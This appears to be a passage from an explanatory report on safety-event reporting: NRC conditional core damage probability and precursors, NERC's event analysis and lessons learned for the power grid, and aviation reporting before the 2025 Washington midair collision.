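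Power plants have a legal duty to send the NRC reports of certain events. Analysts enter the event into a computer model of that particular plant. Because the event has already happened, they set its probability to 1, and then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The result is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = probability of core damage, given that the event occurred

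Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electric grid. The plant has two emergency generators, each with a 2 percent chance of failing. If both fail, a backup pump cools the core until the operators restore power, and there is a 1 percent chance that this fails too. If the failures are independent of each other, then:

CCDP = 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million

Now suppose that the same storm arrives while one of the generators is in pieces for repair. That generator is certain to be unavailable, so its probability of failure is 1:

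CCDP = 1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 200 in a million

In both cases a generator starts, the core stays cool and nobody is hurt, but the second event came 50 times closer to disaster.

The NRC can also assess a fault that it discovers before any storm comes. It then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one generator was broken for 96 days, and that the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average:

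increase = 0.03 × (96 ÷ 365) × (0.0002 − 0.000004) ≈ 1.5 in a million

These numbers are invented, and the plant is much simplified. Real models include many more ways an accident could happen. They also account for a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, disabling both generators, which would raise the first result considerably.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the estimated probability of it leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent one on its list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had a damaged reactor vessel lid and several other faults. The NRC put the probability at 6 in 1,000.

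Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC screened out 141 at the first stage, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. One was a loss of grid power at South Texas Unit 1, rated at 4 in a million. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant was rated higher, at 6 in a million, but did not qualify because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. The NRC uses a higher threshold at some plants for events that force a reactor to shut down. The number of precursors is therefore not a perfect measure of risk either.

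Adding up the probabilities shows differences in risk that counting events misses. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A manager judged only on the count could get a good record by preventing ten minor precursors while ignoring a major one.

Weighting also makes padding pointless. If Site B weighted its near misses this way, its 80 reports about mats and coffee would add almost nothing to its total. But weighting doesn't stop a site from hiding serious events, so the NRC also relies on inspectors. An inspection finding brought to light a tenth precursor for 2024, a generator failure at Waterford for which the plant had filed no event report.

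NRC staff, rather than the plants, calculate the scores, and at least one other analyst checks each result. The plant then has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor. These steps make the score harder to manipulate than an injury rate that a company calculates itself.

Few other industries could copy the calculation in full. A nuclear plant has a fixed set of safeguards, and engineers have estimates of how often each one fails. Even so, the NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to its models until 2017, and most of the models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, which analysts must consider separately. A hospital ward has no such model, but its staff could still ask which safeguards remained when the error was discovered, and give priority to cases with one or none left.

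### Indicators that should not affect pay

A common objection to all of these indicators is that people will learn to game any number that affects their pay. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A manager whose bonus depends on an indicator has all year to find a way around the safeguards, and the person who designed them has probably moved on to other work.

One reply is that companies should use some indicators only to decide where to investigate, never to set pay. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* studied a Korean semiconductor company whose clinic was treating 445 workers for persistent pain in 2016, far fewer than the researchers' survey suggested. The study similarly recommends that the company investigate any department with too many or too few known cases. Under such a rule, Site B would get neither a bonus nor a fine for its 20 reports,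 but someone would ask why it had so few.

Texas City shows a weakness in this reply, because managers who are paid to watch one number may ignore the others. The refinery did track process-safety indicators, including overdue fixes, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves. None of them affected anybody's bonus, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they did not drive the site's performance. The only indicator known to have been removed from the bonus formula got worse afterwards.

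An indicator that doesn't affect pay therefore needs some other consequence, which the company should set in advance. After a serious event, the NRC quickly estimates the risk to help decide how thoroughly to inspect the plant. A company could similarly decide that if staff at any site report fewer than half of the events that machines detect, a team from elsewhere will visit within a month.

If a company still wants to pay for safety, verified fixes are probably the safest thing to reward, because staff could fake one only by convincing an outside inspector that, for example, a new alarm works when it doesn't. Rewarding unverified fixes is riskier. The consultants at Texas City warned that staff tended to tick a safety item off a list and then stop thinking about the danger. Before the explosion, staff had ticked off steps in the tower's startup procedure that nobody had carried out.

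## How the electric grid shares lessons learned, 2003 to today

Electric companies send their reports to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which can punish them, whereas NASA can't punish the pilots who report to it. NERC writes and enforces binding standards for the bulk power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. It also collects accounts of what went wrong on that system and publishes short lessons from them. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), by NERC's chief executive, describes it as a not-for-profit regulator that works with six regional bodies under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

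NERC got its power to punish companies because of a blackout. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Operators at the Ohio utility where it began didn't realise how serious the problem was because their alarm software had stopped working. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress passed a law that made such standards binding, and FERC then chose NERC to write and enforce them.

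This means that NERC, unlike NASA, can try to turn a lesson into a rule if companies ignore it. But it also means that a company reporting its own mistake is reporting to the body that could fine it for that mistake. The reports also come from companies rather than individuals. A pilot decides alone whether to write to NASA, while a control-room operator's mistake reaches NERC only after managers, and perhaps lawyers, have decided how to describe it.

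On the other hand, grid companies can hide less than pilots. When a large power station shuts down unexpectedly, the frequency of the current dips across the interconnected grid, and other companies' instruments record it. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, lists such monitoring tools among its sources of information, along with companies' own reports. Smaller problems are easier to hide. If a control room's screens stop updating for some substations, people outside the company may never find out.

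### From an event to a brief report

Companies must notify NERC and the Department of Energy of certain events within 24 hours, or by the end of the next business day if that is later, according to *Event Analysis & Reporting* from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body. These notices are short and only warn others that something has happened. Companies explain why it happened through a separate, voluntary process, which ReliabilityFirst encourages them to join.

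NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes version 4.0 of this process. Version 5.0 replaced it on January 1, 2024, after ten organisations had sent in 57 comments (Lee, *Event Analysis Process*, 2023). Both versions sort events by their effect on the grid. The table gives some of the thresholds from version 4.0.

| Category | Examples of events |
|---|---|
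| 0 | Anything below the other thresholds that a company thinks others could learn from |
| 1 | Three or more major pieces of equipment shut down when they shouldn't have; a control centre loses important monitoring or control for 30 minutes |
| 2 | Customers lose 300 megawatts (MW) of supply for more than 15 minutes; a nuclear plant loses its outside power |
| 3 | The grid unexpectedly loses 2,000 MW or more of generation or demand |
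| 4 | The same, from 5,001 to 9,999 MW |
| 5 | The same, 10,000 MW or more |

A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW. Version 5.0 changed some of the definitions. For example, a complete loss of monitoring is now in category 2, as *Reliability 201* (Penney, 2024) explains to companies in Texas.

Many category 1 events are near misses. A control centre can lose its monitoring for half an hour without any customer noticing, provided that nothing else goes wrong during that time. In Ohio in 2003, something else did go wrong while the operators had lost their monitoring.

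After an event, the company proposes a category and discusses it with its regional body. In the west, the company sends a draft of a brief report within about 10 days and a final version within about 20. On the form, NERC's *Appendix C Brief Report Template*, the company first gives a short summary that leaves out causes, then measurements such as how much generation shut down and how far the frequency fell. Events in category 3 or above also need a full report, which covers the sequence of events, the causes and the fixes. WECC, the western regional body, allows 60 to 180 days for full reports and any lessons, depending on the category.

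The process is less voluntary in Alberta, where the grid operator, AESO, has written event analysis into its rules, with its own list of categories, in *Section 304.8 Event Analysis* (2024). AESO may publish the resulting lessons and forward the reports to NERC.

### Finding the cause

Penney, who works for the Texas regional body, gives an example of how analysts trace causes. Lightning struck a power line between stations A and B. Relays, which detect faults and disconnect lines, correctly switched that line off. But an oversensitive relay at station C also switched off a healthy line between A and C, and a wrongly wired relay at station B switched off another healthy line between B and D.

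Analysts give each of the three disconnections its own cause codes. Each code has three levels, from general to specific. For example, A2B6C04 means an equipment problem (A2) in which something failed (B6) because it had reached the end of its life (C04).

In the lightning case, the weather caused the first disconnection. The relay settings at station C dated from 2002, and the engineer who chose them had retired. Nobody could work out the reasoning behind them, so the analysts recorded the root cause as missing information. The relay at station B had a mistake in its circuit design. A reviewer missed it, and so did the people who tested the relay before it went into service.

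On its own, the company would probably just rewire the relay. By counting codes from many companies, NERC can find out whether such tests often miss wiring mistakes, which would be a reason to improve the tests everywhere. This only works if analysts code similar events in similar ways, so at WECC at least three experts read the account and submit their codes separately before they discuss it.

The codes can't be better than the investigations behind them. According to Penney, in 60 percent of cause analyses, investigators established how a component failed but not the physical process responsible. They might record that a relay's contacts failed to close, for example, but not that the contacts were dirty. Penney also warns that ageing is a catch-all term and not a cause, although the list of codes has an entry for equipment that reached the end of its life.

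### What a published lesson contains

If other companies could learn from an event, the company involved drafts a lesson. The regional body, NERC staff and industry technical groups review the draft, and NERC publishes it without the company's name. The draft should also leave out vendor-specific details unless the vendor has been consulted.

One lesson from 2025 covers a communication failure between control centres. Several companies lost the ability to monitor and control their equipment, according to Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?*. The failure involved the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run the grid. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a summary by the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, describes the response. Engineers patched the software and introduced new operating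 procedures. Later they changed how the communication software restarts, gave operators a better view of equipment in the field and worked with the vendor to find the root cause.

The advice to other companies is more general:

- Keep the servers in the same place as the operating staff.
- Station some of those staff at the backup control centre during routine operations, not just in emergencies.
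- During maintenance, connect to the system directly and not through a virtual private network.
- Install enough backup servers to avoid a "split brain", a fault in which two parts of a system lose contact and both act as the one in charge.

Some lessons describe problems that a careful company could not easily have found by itself. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises a case from 2022 in which antivirus software made a control centre's servers freeze. The company had tested the software first, but its test servers read and wrote far fewer files than the real ones, so the flaw didn't show. Another lesson from that year covers several companies, all with the same vendor, whose management systems had failed while they were loading new databases. A company that knew only about its own failure might have blamed its staff or its data.

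The guide's summary doesn't name the vendor, so a company would have to ask around to find out whether it has the same product. NERC suggests passing on vendor details through other channels, which protects the vendor but probably reaches fewer people. NASA's analysts face the same conflict when they decide whether to leave an airport's name in a report.

Some lessons aren't about failures. NERC asks companies to record what went well, which few reporting forms do. One lesson describes how a utility prepared for forecast high winds. Another describes how operators responded when a climber reached the top of a tower carrying three high-voltage circuits. They considered what the rest of the grid could handle, switched off all three circuits, and restored them once the climber was down.

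NERC has published lessons since 2010 and keeps them all online. It doesn't publish many, with at least 12 in 2022 and 6 in 2023. On June 25, 2026, it posted two more, about a control system that had to switch to its backup and a loss of telecommunications caused by poor oversight of contractors, according to NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026). ASRS sends out many more alerts, but they pass on unverified reports, while a NERC lesson comes from an investigation that can take months.

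Control Global complains instead that NERC plays down incidents involving computers. It cites the lesson on communication failure and a 2025 lesson about a failed GPS clock, neither of which NERC called cyber-related. The dispute seems to be partly about whether a failure without an attacker counts as cyber-related. But without that label, a company's security staff could overlook the lesson about the clock, even if an attacker could cause the same failure.

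### What the auditors can see

NERC's regional bodies analyse events and also check whether companies have broken the standards. At WECC, different staff do the two jobs, but when the analysts finish with a brief report, they post it to a database that the auditors can open. The auditors screen the report for possible violations and may raise any they find with the company.

The report on cause codes has more protection. It carries a notice that it "cannot be used for compliance monitoring or enforcement purposes", and WECC's analysts don't share it with the auditors.

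The notice protects the analysts' opinions better than it protects the facts. Suppose the three lines in Penney's example had been disconnected at a western company. The auditors would learn from the brief report that two relays had switched off healthy lines. They wouldn't get the analysts' conclusion that a reviewer and a round of testing had both missed the faulty design. But they could still ask the company how the relay came to be wired wrongly, and the company would have to answer.

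A power company that sends in a brief report tells its regulator where to look for possible violations, whereas the FAA normally can't use a pilot's report against the pilot.

Companies still have some reasons to take part. The regulator will usually learn of a big event through the mandatory notice or its own instruments, so companies gain little by staying silent. NERC's penalty guidelines also give a company credit for reporting its own violation, so a company that discovers one while preparing a brief report has a reason to admit it before the auditors read the report. But this credit gives no incentive to a company that has a lesson to share and has broken no rule.

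The public sees much less than the auditors do. It can't read brief reports, and WECC's *Event Analysis & Brief Reports* requires anyone who wants access to sign a non-disclosure agreement. American companies that take part accept that NERC may give their reports to government authorities on request. Large disturbances sometimes get a public report, such as WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance*.

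It is hard to tell how many events companies don't report. One change in the rules suggests that voluntary reporting may depend on mandatory reporting. Since April 2019, the binding standard has made clear that companies must notify NERC about a loss of monitoring or control only if it is complete and lasts at least 30 minutes. NERC still wanted companies to report partial losses voluntarily, because it uses those reports to spot trends. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018-2020* warned that companies might now see less need to report them, but it did not measure a decline.

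### Cold weather in Texas

Publishing a lesson doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. In June 2020, NERC published one about wind turbines that had unexpectedly shut down in cold weather. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused huge power cuts in Texas. The following month, Western Power Pool, which turns NERC's lessons into podcasts, released an episode about the turbines.

Secure the Grid, which campaigns for tougher protection of the grid, told Texas legislators in its *TX SB 1606 Testimony* (2021) that earlier blackouts in 1989 and 2011 had changed nothing, and that at least 125 Texans died during the 2021 blackout. It blamed weak standards, weak enforcement and an industry that preferred to carry on as usual.

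Repeated blackouts fit that explanation and several others. Power companies may have ignored the earlier warnings, or prepared for a storm like the last one and then met a worse one. Or some may have prepared properly while others, or their gas suppliers, did not. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what each power station had done to prepare before 2021, and whether the stations that had prepared kept running.

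Cold-weather precautions have since become binding standards, and another storm has tested them. Winter Storm Fern hit the eastern two-thirds of the United States and parts of eastern Canada from January 23 to 27, 2026. About a million people lost power, mostly because ice brought trees down onto local lines, but bulk power system operators never had to cut customers off to keep the system running. Robb called Fern a near miss and told Congress that far less generation had failed than in Uri or Elliott, the storm of December 2022. He credited years of work protecting equipment from the cold, along with NERC's outreach.

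Robb runs the organisation that did the outreach, and his own testimony gives other explanations for the improvement. Fern was less cold than forecasters first expected. Schools and businesses closed, which reduced demand, and natural gas supplies held up much better than in earlier storms. The Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. Even so, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies between January 24 and February 3, two of them at the highest level. Better preparation very likely helped, but we can't tell from Fern how much of the improvement came from the new standards, the advice or the milder weather. NERC, FERC and the regional bodies planned a joint review, which should compare how individual generators performed.

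### Solar and wind plants that switch off together

NERC followed a second problem more closely as it developed. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which produce the alternating current the grid uses. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage dips for a fraction of a second across a wide area. A plant should keep running, or "ride through" the dip. But if its protective settings are too sensitive, its inverters shut down, and dozens of plants may have the same settings.

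On June 4, 2022, the grid lost 2,555 MW of generation in a disturbance near Odessa, Texas, according to NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* to its work on inverters. That is more than two large nuclear reactors produce. It was one of about 11 events between January 2020 and June 2023 in which inverters caused a loss of 500 MW or more, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2023-01 EOP-004 IBR Event Reporting* (2024).

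Companies had no duty to report many of these events. The thresholds for mandatory notices suited large conventional power stations, which lose a lot of output at a single site, rather than groups of small solar plants that stop at the same moment. NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2023) says that NERC had to rely on the voluntary process for these cases. This is the best evidence that the voluntary process is worth having, since it revealed a danger that the mandatory rule's drafters had not foreseen.

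Getting companies to act was harder. In November 2023, NERC published a lesson about a wind farm that had lost 540 MW. NERC said such failures were happening frequently across the grid because of incorrect protective settings, poorly maintained backup power supplies, and earlier shutdowns whose causes nobody had found.

These repeated failures don't prove that owners ignored the advice, because the number of solar and wind plants was also growing. Suppose that a region has 100 plants and 30 percent of them have bad settings. If advice cuts that share to 15 percent while the number of plants rises to 300, the number of plants with bad settings goes up:

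100 × 30% = 30 plants before

300 × 15% = 45 plants after

With these invented numbers, the advice would halve the share of faulty plants, but the grid would still be in more danger than before. A regulator might therefore lose patience with advice that is working. Unlike plant-by-plant advice, a rule that applies to new plants before they connect can keep up with growth in the number of plants.

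In October 2023, FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023) ordered NERC to write binding standards for inverters, and attached a list of the reports and guidance NERC had already published on the subject. Some of NERC's members, who include the companies that would have to comply, did not want the resulting standards. In November 2024, NERC overrode them and sent the proposed standards to FERC, according to Concentric (2024), a consulting firm.

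One of these standards makes event analysis mandatory. According to pv magazine, a plant's owner must look for any change in output of at least 20 MW that also amounts to at least 10 percent of the plant's capacity and happens within four seconds. The owner must then find the cause and correct it. If a 150 MW solar plant suddenly loses 30 MW of output when lightning strikes a distant line, the new standard requires its owner to investigate. Under the voluntary process, the owner could restart the inverters without investigating, because the event is far too small for any category above 0.

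Changing the rule on mandatory notices took longer. NERC was already working on the change in 2023 and put the new version on its board's agenda for June 2026 (NERC, 2026). It kept relying on volunteers to fill the gap for three years after identifying it.

### Data centres that drop off the grid

RTO Insider's *NERC Report Highlights Data Center Load Loss Issues* reports that data centres accounted for all of a sudden drop of about 1,500 MW in electricity demand in July 2024. Their equipment had disconnected from the grid in response to voltage disturbances, much as badly set inverters do, but the grid lost demand instead of supply. Power stations were then producing more than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring them back to normal.

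The event was manageable, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, but a larger one might not be. It could also get worse if the data centres all reconnect at once.

NERC had been analysing similar losses in Texas and the eastern grid since 2022. NERC (2026) says that planners' studies had not predicted them. Data centres are not the only cause. At a February conference held by NERC (2026), the Texas grid operator listed the large customers that had dropped off its network after faults since 2023, and several of the events involved a single industrial site. The operator also reported that large customers that had gone through its approval process were already using up to 5,728 MW and that it had approved planning studies for another 14,123 MW, so the problem could grow quickly.

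NERC responded in stages, most of which appear in a timeline by Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*:

| Date | What NERC did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Set up a task force on large customers |
| July 2025 | Published a paper on their characteristics and risks |
| September 2025 | Issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends action |
| January 2026 | Published a review of cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during faults |
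| May 2026 | Issued a Level 3 alert, which requires action |

The review of cryptocurrency mines, announced in NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026), found that they have the same weakness. It also looked at how the mines return to the grid afterwards and what role their cooling systems play.

A Level 3 alert demands much more of companies than a published lesson, which they can ignore without anyone knowing. The May alert contained seven essential actions and 33 questions, which companies had to answer by August 3, 2026, according to NYSRC's *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026). NERC learns from the answers which companies say they have acted on its advice, although a company that answers "yes" has not necessarily changed any equipment. Responses to the earlier Level 2 alert helped convince NERC that data centres' demand could grow very fast over the next four years and that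 the risks needed a stronger response.

NERC also couldn't require the data centres' owners to answer the alert, because they aren't on its register, so it sent the questions to the companies that plan and run the grid. A grid company can measure how much demand disappeared and when, but it can't see the owner's settings, which determine how far the voltage may fall before the computers switch to backup power. It may be able to write such limits into a new customer's contract, but it has less power over a data centre that is already connected.

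NERC plans to register the owners of large loads such as data centres. Its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) sets out the steps: agree on criteria, notify the organisations that meet them, and then apply reliability standards to those organisations. EEPower reports that the new category would cover sites with a demand of at least 20 MW. Until then, the people who know why a data centre disconnected have no duty to tell NERC, so the engineers who need the explanation depend on voluntary answers.

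## The 2025 Washington collision and whether reports prevent accidents

Grid engineers often can't find out why a data centre disconnected, because its owner has no duty to tell them. Aviation officials had far more information before a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. Radar had recorded thousands of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters around Reagan National Airport, and pilots and controllers had reported some of them. Controllers had also asked the FAA to move the helicopter route where the collision later happened, because it ran too close to a runway's approach path, but the FAA left it where it was.

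### What aviation has added to ASRS

Airline pilots can now report to their employer through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). At PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the reports, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident. Pilots refused to send reports to the FAA in 1975 but now send them to this committee, perhaps because their union also sits on it. Controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), and a separate exchange lets reviewers compare the pilot's and controller's accounts of the same event.

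Airlines also study flight-recorder data, a practice called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The data can reveal events that pilots never mention. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. PSA counts these commands in its recorded data whether or not the crew writes a report.

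Many airlines pool their reports and flight data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, removes identifying details, combines the data with other sources such as radar and weather records, and shows participants the results. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It looks for patterns and does not evaluate single events. PSA waited three to six months for newly submitted data to appear in ASIAS.

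### How the aircraft collided

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. It was lined up for runway 1 when the controller asked the crew to circle out over the Potomac River and land on runway 33, which about 7 percent of northbound landings used. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river on Helicopter Route 4 for a pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles.

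About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor on board replied that he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and he may have been looking at a different one or at none. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes gave this reply before he had found the traffic if he knew it was far away.

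About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, about one second after the jet's crew saw the helicopter.

The maximum altitude on that part of Route 4 was 200 feet, so the helicopter was too high. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Crews check their altimeters on the ground to within 75 feet, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). A permitted altimeter error could therefore eliminate that gap. Several Army pilots had assumed that the altitudes on the chart kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had never designed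 the route to do that.

### What the records contained

After the accident, investigators compared several sets of records.

| Record | Close encounters near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, unions and the FAA reviewed them |
| Collision-avoidance commands received on the ground | About 15 a month from all traffic, April 2023 to March 2025 | ASIAS could have used them but did not monitor them |
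| The FAA's automatic risk detector | 390 a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed some, mainly for broken rules |
| The FAA's radar records | 5.6 a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to early 2025 | The FAA did not use them to count encounters |

The radar records contained 348 encounters within 500 feet and 4,067 within 1,000 feet. Dividing those totals by the monthly averages gives about 62 months of data, but the stated period is 86 months, so the records probably have gaps.

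Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably not near misses. Two aircraft can pass safely three-quarters of a mile apart if each crew knows where the other is going. The more worrying encounters, those within 500 feet, occurred about 67 times a year, while pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports a year on close calls with helicopters. Even if every report described an encounter within 500 feet, pilots reported only about a quarter of those encounters. Some pilots had the helicopter in sight and saw nothing to report, and others never knew it was there.

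ASRS also had relevant reports. Homendy cites one from June 2013, in which an airliner approaching runway 19 received a collision-avoidance command because a helicopter was passing below it. Another, from July 2015, describes a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre as flight 5342. Almost ten years before the collision, a reader of the second report could have learned how it might happen, but ASRS reports can't show how often aircraft came that close.

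The automatic records were incomplete too. The collision-avoidance system gives no climb or descend commands to an airliner descending below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms so close to the ground. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, where airliners fly higher, but it couldn't use these commands to detect the danger beside the runway. The traffic warnings that come before the commands continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them in their flight data. PSA required its pilots to report the commands but not the warnings, so its rule didn't cover encounters too low for commands either.

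### Who knew what

Homendy's figures show that the Army knew the least. It took no part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. An Army official testified that the Defense Department required such monitoring but had declined to pay for it. The battalion that flew these routes had no hazard reports about them on file, and pilots in its parent brigade had filed none on any subject in the year before the accident.

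Fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports, since investigators found that Army pilots felt able to raise concerns with their safety officers and commanders. The pilots gave no reason for not filing. Based on research on other pilots, the NTSB suggests that filing may take too much effort or that people may doubt it will change anything. The safety staff also had little time to follow up, because until shortly before the accident the brigade's one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety. These units had something close to a just culture, which may be necessary for reporting, but the Army still received no reports.

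PSA and the two main unions reviewed reports regularly, but none identified an increased risk of collision with helicopters. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but not with the military. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know when they had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, because nobody told them and many of their aircraft lacked the equipment to warn them. One operator changed its procedures after it found out.

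The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to nearly all of this information. Its automatic detector flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Reviewers usually checked whether someone had broken a rule and didn't normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. If a pilot had properly accepted responsibility for keeping clear of the other aircraft by eye, a reviewer could find no violation even when the two passed very close.

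### The controllers' proposal

In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Controllers in the airport's tower then set up a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. In later years they again proposed moving it. Members of the group told investigators that senior managers never explained why they hadn't adopted the idea.

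The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care where they were likely to meet airliners. The FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and its rules for this kind of chart did not include them. Its reasons did not address whether aircraft were getting too close.

The FAA had other chances to find the problem. Its rules required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but it could not produce records of any. In 2021, GAO called on it to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators in the area, but the tower still had no formal process for this when the accident happened.

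The probable cause in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA, which placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. It also includes the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to ensure its pilots understood altimeter errors. The report lists poor data sharing only as a contributing factor.

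### Did reporting fail, or did management?

The argument that reporting failed is that Army pilots filed no reports, airline pilots reported a minority of the closest encounters, and experienced reviewers who read the ASAP and ATSAP reports saw no special danger. If this is right, aviation should rely less on voluntary reports and more on radar, which records an encounter even if nobody notices it.

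On the other reading, reporting worked but management ignored the result, so more reports would only have repeated what controllers had already told the FAA. Some evidence suggests that tower staff had used reports to identify a hotspot where the aircraft later collided. They proposed a remedy and sent it to the organisation that could approve it.

The second reading explains the FAA's part in the accident better. The controllers made their proposal more than a decade before the collision, so they weren't judging the risk in hindsight. The FAA had been just as slow to act on TWA's letter before Flight 514 crashed in 1974. Sending reports to NASA did not solve this problem, because NASA can't make the FAA redesign a route. Still, hindsight can make an ordinary series of close calls look like an obvious warning, and without a standard measure of "too close" it is hard to say whether Washington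 was worse than other busy airports.

Missing reports probably mattered more inside the Army, which didn't need the FAA's permission to change how it flew. If its commanders had known how often their helicopters set off airliners' alarms, they could have told crews to wait whenever a jet was landing on runway 33. Learning of such events was enough to make one operator change its procedures, but we can't know whether the Army would have done the same.

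Even at the FAA, reporting worked less well than the number of reports suggests. Controllers said they were comfortable using ATSAP, and people filed 520 reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist refused to speak to investigators until her retirement was final, and then described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices and events that people had not reported as required. Staff may feel safe reporting a single event and still be afraid to argue with managers about its cause.

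### What has changed since

The FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the accident, and later removed the whole route. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026, including 33 to the FAA. Among other things, it asked the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft have been involved in one. It also asked the Army to survey its helicopter pilots about what stops them from reporting.

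The NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its safety recommendations on the collision unacceptable (Airways, *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*). In August, Skores (2026) reported that aircraft were still getting too close to each other (*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*). In October, an Army report found systemic failures behind the collision, according to Bash (2026) (*New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision*).

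Congress had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the airspace independently. Their first report, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, came out in November 2026. The Academies' committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to identify new hazards or to check whether its fixes worked, and had tended to correct individual breaches of procedure without asking what made them likely. The committee also found that the Army's risk assessment for the accident flight did not explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. A second report will examine the records of close calls involving military aircraft.

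Some of the hazards remain. Committee members said that controllers at the airport had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations that month, AIN reported, although pilots using the chart are supposed to expect them. After the accident, the FAA added the word "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in its usage makes the altitude optional. Under the FAA's 2007 agreement with the Army, the same altitudes are mandatory unless a controller authorises something else. A helicopter pilot who receives no altitude from the controller therefore has conflicting official guidance on whether the chart's altitude is binding.

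### The order to keep shared information private

On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order that protects safety information from public release if companies or other groups share it voluntarily through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. This government-industry partnership, which grew out of the board that ran ASIAS, looks for hazards that affect more than one organisation. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether members have made recommended improvements, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The public generally can't obtain this material through freedom of information requests, and the protection can last indefinitely.

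The order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and certain other misconduct. The FAA may publish de-identified or combined information to explain a rule change or to warn others. ASRS continues as before.

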